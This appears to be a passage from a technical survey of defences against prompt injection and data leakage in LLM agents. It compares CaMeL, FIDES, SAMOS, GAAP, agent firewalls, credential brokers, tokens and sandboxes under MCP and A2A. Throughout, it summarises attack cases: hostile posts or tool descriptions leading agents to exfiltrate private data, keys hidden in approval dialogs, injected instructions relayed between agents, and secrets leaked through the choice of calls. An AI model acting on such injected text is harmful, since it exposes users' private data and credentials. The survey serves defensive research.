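Declassification has a counterpart for integrity, called endorsement, in which the user vouches for untrusted data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email listing ten tasks, which the user can endorse once instead of approving ten separate actions. For confidential data, the paper's agent, PRUDENTIA, instead asks the user about each call that would release it, because whether a release is appropriate often depends on the situation.

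An approval is only useful if the agent then sends what the user approved. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) ties each approval to a hash of the complete call, so changing any argument cancels the approval. The approval prompt also has to show the data being sent. The hash would not have helped the Cursor user in Invariant Labs' test, who approved a call without being able to see the key inside it.

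Hosts can also release data without asking the user. Under robust declassification, a call may break the reader rule if it meets the trust rule. *Flowsh* (2026) explains that data can then reach unauthorised readers, but only when an attacker could not have influenced the release. The reasoning is that an agent that has read nothing untrusted is probably doing what its user wants. The approach avoids many user prompts, but it depends on what the host counts as untrusted.

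### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presented CaMeL, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes how it works. The planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program for the whole task before seeing any data. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks the source of every value. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments against the operator's policies.

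CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot add a step to the plan. A hotel's reply can determine which branch of the program runs, such as trying the next hotel if no room is free, but it cannot make the agent open the user's email unless the program already includes that step. An attacker could still tamper with the text that a permitted step sends, which the policies on arguments are meant to catch.

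In *Language-Based Agent Control*, every model tested with CaMeL resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks, even without policies on arguments. Planning in advance therefore stops many attacks by itself.

It also makes the agent less flexible. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several agents had to solve together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In some failures, the agent found out halfway through that it needed a step the program lacked. In others, one agent returned data for the wrong machine or period, and the program carried on with it. A booking program could likewise carry on after a travel company offered a room for the wrong nights.

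The extra planning also requires more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

### FIDES

FIDES plans one step at a time. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's labels with the label of the planning model's context and hides only the parts that would make the context's label stricter. The planning model can open a hidden value, but the context then takes on that value's label, which further restricts later tool calls.

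FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. If two users have identical public data but different secrets, and the agent takes the same steps for both, an outsider who can see only the public effects of those steps will see no difference. The guarantee does not cover what the outsider could infer if the agent took different steps for the two users.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 by hiding data alone, and to zero when it also used its policy checks, which provide the security guarantee.

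The paper reports that, with GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks. On average over the four settings, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the basic agent with checks and 84% for the basic agent without them. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, used the hidden data better, and with the checks off, FIDES on o1 came within 6.3% of the basic agent.

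Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that the 84% figure overstates the undefended agent's performance. Real products ask the user to approve consequential actions, and they say a fair comparison should count those approvals. With the o3-mini model, a basic agent that needed approval for every such action required 48.2 approvals across its successful tasks. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4 without reducing the number of completed tasks, and FIDES needed 18.8. FIDES completed 50.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3% for the basic agent.

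PRUDENTIA improves on this by telling the planning model the rules, so that it can look for a plan that complies. It completed 59.1% of tasks without user approval. With another model, o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%. These counts assume that the user reads each request properly and refuses the harmful ones.

FIDES can also be expensive to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents on 17 tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. FIDES used 51.7 million input tokens and cost $76.07, while CaMeL used 3.0 million and cost $5.40. An undefended agent used 1.8 million, but the defended agents had up to five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the difference. Costa and colleagues had not tried to make FIDES efficient.

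### SAMOS

CaMeL and FIDES both change how an agent plans. SAMOS, a system presented in Ntousakis's (2026) Brown University master's thesis, *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, leaves the agent's planning unchanged and puts the checks in a gateway that all the agent's MCP calls pass through. SAMOS labels tools instead of individual pieces of data. Each tool has one confidentiality level, high or low, for the sources it reads and another for the places it writes to. A session starts at the low level and takes on the levels of the tools it uses, and the gateway blocks any call that the operator's policy forbids at that point.

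The thesis tests SAMOS on one known case, in which a hostile post in a public GitHub project led an agent to copy private data into that project. SAMOS blocked the agent when it tried to open the private project after reading the public post. This block is stricter than the reader rule, which would have let the agent read the private project and then stopped it from publishing its contents. A legitimate task that needed both projects would also fail, so Ntousakis suggests using separate sessions for such work.

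Labels on tools are simpler to maintain than labels on data, but a tool that can read both public and private projects has no single correct label. Its developer would have to split it in two or make it report the level of each result. The thesis reports neither a task completion rate nor computing overhead, so SAMOS is hard to compare with the other systems.

### Which systems trust tool descriptions

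The AgentDojo attacks hide instructions in data such as emails and web pages. Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that tool descriptions are trusted. According to Kolluri and colleagues, PRUDENTIA, FIDES and CaMeL all make this assumption and leave poisoned tool descriptions out of scope. Blocking every AgentDojo attack is therefore no evidence that a defense would stop the malicious descriptions in ContextLeak or MCPTox.

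In the Lisbon example, whether the access token is sent depends largely on how the host combines the two rules. If the host treats the travel company's skill entry as trusted, the orchestrator has read nothing untrusted when it decides to send the token. Under robust declassification, the call therefore meets the trust rule and goes through. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages works this way, allowing any message that the agent drafted in a trusted context. If the host applies the reader rule to every call, it blocks the token because the travel company is not a permitted recipient.

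FIDES could therefore limit the damage from a false description if an operator made the reader rule compulsory and labelled the conversation and credentials as private, but none of these studies tested that setup.

The FIDES algorithm allows outside descriptions to be labelled as untrusted, because the label on a model's output already takes account of the tool definitions that the model received. However, this labelling would make the trust rule block every consequential action, because an agent has to read a description before it can use the tool, and every later decision would then count as untrusted.

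*ACE* (2025), from Northeastern University, addresses this with a system that first writes an abstract plan, such as "find a hotel, then book it", using only trusted information, and then matches the steps to installed apps. A malicious app therefore cannot add a step to the plan, although the agent might still choose it for an existing step. The system also puts barriers between the apps' data.

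*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and Tsai, 2026) presents GAAP, which lets users specify who may receive which private data, then tracks that data within and across tasks. Its guarantee does not depend on the model or prompt being free of attacks, so a deceptive description should not be able to override a correct permission. Stanley, Verma and Tsai report that GAAP blocked every disclosure attack they tried, with only a small loss of usefulness.

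| System | What it assumes about outside tools | Would it stop the access token in the Lisbon example? |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Descriptions are trusted | Only with a policy that forbids this recipient |
| FIDES, PRUDENTIA | Descriptions are trusted | Only if the reader rule is compulsory and the token is labelled |
| SAMOS | Tools behave correctly | Only if the administrator's labels and policy forbid the call |
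| ACE | Apps may be malicious | The planning stage should not add such a step |
| GAAP | The agent's model may be under attack | Yes, if the user has not permitted the release |
| Monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* | Skills and model output are untrusted, but tool registration is trusted | Yes, if the registration does not allow a token |

Because the monitor relies on registration, its protection depends on whoever registers the tool. An administrator who writes the list of permitted arguments can leave out the access token, but if the administrator copies the provider's schema instead, the provider again controls which arguments are permitted.

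### Mistakes in the labels

A guarantee based on labels doesn't cover data with the wrong label. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature in 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the framework treats results from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public by default. A developer who forgets to label a medical calendar would get no protection for it and no warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

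Automatic labelling could help, but the classifier in *ToolMinimize* found only 43% to 70% of personal items, depending on the category. A filter that relied on it could let through more than half of the items in some categories.

Labels can also come from the tool's provider, who knows the tool best but may be the attacker. Microsoft's prototypes let an MCP server attach labels to its results and advertise a policy for calls to its tools. This works for a server the user already trusts. A hostile server could advertise a policy that lets it receive any data, so the host needs its own rules for unfamiliar providers. GitHub and OpenAI have worked on a proposal for standard trust and sensitivity annotations in MCP, but it was still a draft in March 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

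*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a signature on a tool's documentation might justify looser labels. But a signature on documentation, like one on an agent card, does not show that the contents are true.

Even careful labels can be wrong for a particular task. With a fixed label, the host would withhold the hospital's address even when the user wants a hotel nearby. The host could ask the user about every such case, but the user might then approve requests carelessly. Without asking, the host has to block some useful calls or allow some harmful ones.

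### What the choice of a call reveals

An agent can reveal a secret without putting it in any argument. Suppose it asks a hotel about step-free access only when the user's calendar contains a medical appointment. Each message could pass the reader rule, but a company that knew the agent's habits could infer the appointment from the question. Paul's attack on the Claude app worked similarly, because the links Claude chose to open revealed the user's details.

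One choice between two options reveals at most one bit, but ten such choices can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The yes-or-no answers that FIDES can release add up in the same way, so an operator who relaxes the rules for them should also limit how many an agent may give.

Explicit secrecy permits such leaks. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee, non-interference, under which secrets may not affect anything an outsider can observe. They rejected it as too restrictive because an agent that had read anything confidential could hardly use a public tool afterwards.

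CaMeL's code has a related weakness. Its interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even when untrusted data determined which branch of the program set it, according to an analysis by Garby, Gordon and Sands that Peters-Gill and colleagues cite. The analysis also found that CaMeL can leak information when it retries a failed program, because the pattern of failures may depend on a secret.

### Labels between agents and organisations

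Labels protect data only while every program that handles it respects them. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how labels can disappear even when each agent runs CaMeL. Their system had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained a hostile instruction. The database agent and the orchestrator treated the instruction as untrusted data, but the orchestrator included the summary in its written request to the notification agent. The notification agent trusted the whole request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

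Their extension, multi-CaMeL, separates each request into an instruction and a set of named values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their labels when they reach the next agent. The team tested five models on 949 attack cases each. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The extension lowered success on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

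Even without a defence, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so the benchmark cannot show how much protection CaMeL adds for that model. The researchers also ran all the systems without policies on arguments, so they measured whether an attacker could change the agents' plans, not whether the labels stopped confidential data from leaving.

Multi-CaMeL also has to run on every agent. A company can arrange that for its own agents. It can also put a guard at each hand-off, like the one Liu and colleagues tested, or use a system such as *SafeFlow* (2026), which fixes a set of labels before a run and has explicit rules for when to block or release data. But the company cannot impose any of these on an outside provider, and *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) notes that A2A agents are opaque, which makes verification harder. The boundary described in *If Agents Were Angels,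 No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) checks an agent's tool calls without trusting the agent, but it does not secure messages between agents.

The orchestrator could attach a label to the Lisbon booking that allows only the hotel to receive the guest's name, but a dishonest travel company could ignore it. The host therefore has to assume that the company will keep everything in a message when deciding whether to send it, and use other measures, such as single-use credentials, to limit what the company can do with the data.

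## Limiting what recipients, credentials and connections can carry

Labels protect data only if the host can tell where each value came from. Even when it can't, the host can still give the model less data to send, keep credentials out of the model's reach, restrict where programs can connect, and ask the user before sending data out.

### A smaller context for each recipient

Data minimisation means giving each recipient only the data needed for its part of the task. With an agent, this limit has to apply first to the model that writes to the recipient. In the Lisbon booking, the host could open a new context for dealing with the travel company and include only the city, dates, number of guests and price limit. A model working from that context cannot reveal the hospital appointment, whatever the company requests in its skill entry, because the context doesn't mention it.

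The host has to choose what goes into the new context before the company's text can influence the choice. If the main model reads the skill entry and then writes the brief for the new context, a false claim in the entry could lead it to include the appointment. A small context also means more questions for the user. For example, the company might reasonably ask whether the guest needs step-free access, and the model would have to ask the user.

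Narrow parameters limit what a call can hold. A date field can hold little more than a date, whereas a notes field can hold a whole conversation. For a tool that needs no input, such as a clock, Model Context Protocol recommends a schema that accepts only an empty object, but it also permits a looser one that accepts any fields the model adds. A hostile provider can choose the looser schema, so the host needs its own, narrower version to check calls against. Maintaining these schemas is manageable for a company with a dozen approved tools, but not for someone who connects a new server every week.

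In the current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), providers can mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into an HTTP header, where proxies along the way can read it. The specification advises against doing this with passwords, tokens or personal data, but the provider decides which parameters to mark. This version also schedules for removal an option that let a server request context from all the host's connected servers, according to the MCP list of changes.

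### Judging what a task needs

Minimisation requires a standard for what a recipient needs and in how much detail. Contextual integrity, the theory behind PrivacyChecker, bases this standard on the norms of the setting where the information was first shared. A patient tells a hospital about an illness so that its staff can treat it. Passing that information to a hotel breaks those norms, even though the patient told the hospital freely. An agent can properly tell the hotel which part of town a guest wants to stay in, because travellers routinely mention this when they book.

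The theory is harder to apply where norms have not settled, and people have had little time to form norms about what one company's agent may ask another company's agent. Even when norms are settled, someone has to turn them into rules that software can apply.

### Two firewalls between agents

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi et al.) describes a system with one filter between the user's stored data and the assistant, and another between the assistant and the outside agent.

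The first filter, the data abstraction firewall, makes personal details less precise before the assistant reads them. A home address becomes "the Paris area", and an exact age becomes "adult". The filter is a language model, but it receives only the stored data and a set of rules. It doesn't receive the outside agent's messages, so that agent cannot use them to make it release more.

In the second filter, a model converts each incoming message into fixed fields, such as room type and price per night, and ordinary software then checks every field and discards anything the format does not allow. Names of hotels and airlines cannot come from a fixed list, so the software replaces them with labels such as "hotel_1". A request for the guest's prescriptions has no matching field, so the assistant never receives it.

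The team tested both filters on ConVerse, the benchmark in which an outside agent asks for private details and gives plausible reasons. These are GPT-5's results on the travel tasks:

| Protection | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Manipulation attacks that succeeded | Required parts of the plan completed (privacy tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Data abstraction only | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
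| Message conversion only | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

Message conversion reduced privacy leaks more than data abstraction did, even though the assistant still had access to all the private data. Most of GPT-5's leaks therefore seem to have depended on the request reaching the model. With both filters, the other three models leaked in 7% to 9% of travel attacks. Across travel, insurance and property combined, the rate was 10.2% for GPT-5 and 16.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.

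Abdelnabi and colleagues also compared their system with an adaptation of AirGapAgent, an earlier design that either passes a piece of data in full or blocks it. Privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time with AirGapAgent and 5.5% with the two firewalls. For data that the task needed in some form, the difference was smaller (76.2% and 23.8%). The comparison favours the firewalls because it used only the two travel users whose conversations their rules were based on. This advantage was probably small, because GPT-5's leak rate was only about three percentage points higher for users the rules were not based on.

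The researchers read every remaining privacy failure and found that the assistant had usually shared the right kind of information in too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. In other cases, a permitted field held free text with extra details. Several vague details can also together identify a person, and the firewalls do not check for that.

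In the Lisbon booking, the abstraction firewall would not remove a hospital appointment that the user had typed into the conversation, because it filters what the assistant retrieves from storage. The fixed format also suits bookings better than open-ended work such as programming, where many fields would have to hold free text. The rules came from recorded conversations, which show what people and assistants did, not what users would approve of on reflection.

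### Sending sensitive data around the agents

*Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025), a fuller version of Louck and colleagues' proposal, recommends that agents not handle the most sensitive data at all. The most far-reaching of its seven proposed changes to A2A is direct transfer, in which payment details and identity documents go straight from the user to the service. In the Lisbon example, the user would enter a card number on the hotel's payment page and neither agent would see it, though the agents could still leak the rest of the conversation.

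The proposal also adds a task state that halts the work until the user consents. A2A's existing state for missing input does not ensure consent, because the orchestrator's model can supply the input without asking anyone. Other changes include stronger identity checks, narrower permissions, compliance with payment rules, tokens that expire within 30 seconds to five minutes, and a single approval for a series of payments.

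The evidence for these seven changes is thin. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* describes an experiment in which researchers told one agent to keep a secret and built a second agent that extracted it. This supports the premise that an instruction is a poor way to protect a secret, but it does not measure how much the changes would help. According to the abstract, tests with prompt injections showed that the improved protocol leaks substantially less, but the paper gives no leak rate.

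### Credentials that the model never sees

Some tools need a credential on every call, so it is impractical for the user to supply it directly each time. A credential broker can add it instead. The model writes a call that contains the tool's name and arguments but no password or key. The broker, a program that runs outside the model and any environment where the agent runs code, checks that the call may use the account. It then puts the credential in the request's header, sends the request to the one service registered for that credential, and returns only the result to the model.

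A misleading description cannot make an agent leak a key that is not in its context. The broker also prevents leaks through printed output, as long as scripts never receive the key either. A copy of the key in a settings file or an environment variable would make the broker ineffective.

In MCP, the client already handles much of this by storing the access token and attaching it to requests. A2A has moved in the same direction. An early text from Google let clients pass extra credentials as data inside a message in some cases, but version 1.0 uses a separate channel by default. Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* also reports that version 1.0 removed two outdated login methods, one of which required users to give their password to the client program.

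The identifier that an MCP server uses to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, is a credential that still passes through the model. If the server has no login, anyone who holds the identifier can open the basket. Model Context Protocol advises such servers to make the identifiers hard to guess and to limit how long they last. For servers with a login, its *Security Best Practices* forbids treating possession of the identifier as proof of identity.

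A broker keeps the credential secret but still lets the model use the account. In Invariant Labs' second test, the agent sent the user's emails to an attacker without anyone learning the email password.

### What a stolen token still permits

Access tokens can limit the damage if a credential leaks. A token can specify which service may accept it, which actions it allows and when it expires. For the Lisbon trip, a well-designed token might allow one booking at one hotel, for at most 300 euros, within five minutes.

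A thief who obtains the token before it expires can still make that booking, perhaps for a worse room. If the token also allows its holder to view the reservation, the thief can copy the guest's name and email address and keep them after the token expires. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that requests with stolen tokens look legitimate, so the hotel would see nothing unusual. Short lifetimes therefore help most with tokens that someone finds later in a log or a published transcript, and much less against a dishonest recipient whose software can use a token within a second.

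The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires a server to reject tokens issued for any other service and forbids it from passing a client's token on to another service. A token stolen from a weather server should therefore not give access to the user's email. These rules apply only to servers that use MCP's authorisation system, and they depend on those servers checking the tokens they receive.

Narrow permissions are harder to achieve. Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal permissions and adding more when an operation needs them, because one broad token can expose unrelated data. But if a server doesn't specify which permissions it needs at first, the client requests every permission the server lists, because a general-purpose client has no basis for choosing among them. Ordinary websites have a similar problem. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* cites a study by Dimova and colleagues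 in which 18.5% of web login systems using the OAuth standard requested unnecessary permissions.

Long tasks also make it harder to keep tokens narrow and short-lived. The Agentic AI Foundation says that clients should keep the permissions they have already requested when they ask for more. It also says they can obtain refresh tokens, which renew access without another login. An agent that only needed to read a calendar in the morning may therefore be able to change it by the afternoon, and a leaked refresh token can outlast many access tokens. For apps that cannot securely store a secret of their own, MCP requires the login service to replace the refresh token regularly.

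### Allowlists and sandboxes

An outbound allowlist restricts which sites a program can contact. The usual design sends all traffic through a proxy that refuses any domain not on the list. This can stop a script from sending a key to an unknown server, or an agent from opening a web address with private data in it.

The proxy checks the destination, but the harm may depend on which account there receives the data. For example, a company that allows an email service allows messages to everyone that service can reach. In the Claude Cowork leak, a proxy that accepted only the user's own credential for Anthropic's domain would have blocked the uploads to the attacker's account. A proxy that does not decrypt the traffic can read only the domain, so it cannot tell one account or form from another.

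The list also has to apply to every program that makes requests. In PromptArmor's test of Copilot Cowork, Teams contacted the attacker's site to load images, so restricting the agent's own connections would not have been enough.

A sandbox restricts what a program can read and change, and where it can connect. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends running local servers in one, with minimal access to files and the network. Both restrictions are necessary because a script that can read the user's keys may find a permitted site to send them to, and a script with open network access can send out any file the sandbox lets it read. A sandbox on the user's machine does not restrict a remote tool, which still receives the arguments the agent sends.

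The same guidance recommends an outbound proxy for MCP clients that run on servers, but that proxy is meant to stop a hostile server from directing the client to addresses inside the operator's own network. Unless the operator adds further rules, the proxy would let data out to any public site.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a preview feature that connects Claude to tools inside a company's private network without opening them to the internet. This keeps outsiders away from the tools but does not by itself restrict what Claude does with the results the tools return. An agent that also has a web or email tool therefore needs separate limits on outgoing data.

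### What the user has to see

Asking the user before sending data is the most flexible control, since only the user knows whether the hotel should be told about the hospital. But the dialog must show the recipient and the complete data. In Invariant Labs' first test, Cursor's dialog hid the private key from the user. The recipient should appear as a verified domain or account, because a dishonest provider can choose any display name.

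The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has stricter rules for commands and logins than for conversation data. A client that offers one-click installation of a local server must show the exact, full command. When a server acts as a go-between for another company's service, its consent page must show which permissions the client requests and where the tokens will go. MCP only recommends showing the arguments of an ordinary tool call, which can include conversation data.

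Even a complete dialog fails if the user approves it out of habit. Kolluri et al. and Ameur et al. counted prompts but did not test how people respond to them. Model Context Protocol also describes users refusing a dialog because it lists too many permissions, but gives no figures. It is therefore unclear how well a prompt protects users who have already seen a few dozen.

One response is to ask for approval less often, as with Louck and colleagues' single approval for a series of payments, but a mistaken approval then covers the whole series. Companies can also approve connections centrally. According to Anthropic, an administrator can authorise a connector, which links Claude to an outside service, and employees then have it from their first login without any setup. This spares employees a prompt they might accept without thinking, but an administrator's mistake affects all of them, and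 the administrator cannot know what they will later type into a conversation.

### What the specifications and official guidance demand

| Protocol | Required | Recommended | Left to implementers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, July 2026 | Servers with authorisation accept only tokens issued for them and do not forward them; clients and servers store tokens securely | Short-lived tokens; showing the user a tool's inputs; letting a person refuse a call; logging tool use | How to obtain and enforce consent |
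| A2A 1.0 | Encryption in production; a separate channel, by default, for credentials needed during a task | Binding such a credential to the agent that asked for it; verifying signed cards | What a permission granted during a task covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it |

MCP's principles say that hosts should obtain consent before they expose user data, but the protocol itself cannot enforce this, as TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* notes, citing the specification. A host that does not ask for consent can still exchange valid messages with every server.

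In A2A, a remote agent can stop partway through a task and ask for further authorisation. The request passes back along the chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the A2A specification deliberately does not define the resulting permission, so one company could treat a "yes" as covering a single booking while another treats it as lasting until the user objects. AGNTCY offers its own identity system to fill this gap, so it has an interest in drawing attention to it.

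The NSA's guidance of May 2026 describes gaps that organisations need to close before they use MCP where security is critical. According to TechInformed, these include poor approval procedures, weak management of tokens over their lifetime and limited audit logs. The guidance mainly makes the organisation that deploys an agent responsible for choices that the specification leaves open, and does not change the protocol itself.

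### Which routes each control closes

No control in the table covers every route, and several depend on the host, not the outside provider, setting the limits.

| Control | Routes it closes or narrows | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate context for each recipient | Unrelated conversation in tool arguments, messages and web addresses | Misuse of data the task needs; scripts that read files |
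| Narrow parameters set by the host | Free text in tool arguments | Messages to remote agents; scripts; rendered content |
| Firewalls between agents | Most requests for excess detail in messages | Details the rules permit; anything the user typed; scripts |
| Direct transfer to the service | Payment and identity data in arguments and messages | The rest of the conversation; misuse by the service |
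| Credential broker | Credentials in arguments, messages and printed output | Conversation data; misuse of the account through a trusted tool; keys stored elsewhere |
| Short-lived, narrow tokens | None, but they limit what a thief can do with a leaked token | Permitted actions until expiry; data already copied |
| Outbound allowlist | Web addresses, rendered content and script connections that lead to unlisted sites, if all traffic passes through it | Approved tools and agents; wrong accounts at listed sites |
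| Sandbox | Scripts that read files outside it or connect to blocked sites | Files inside it; arguments to remote tools; messages |
| User approval with full arguments and recipient | Tool calls and messages that the user reads and refuses | Scripts' own connections; rendered content; prompts approved out of habit |
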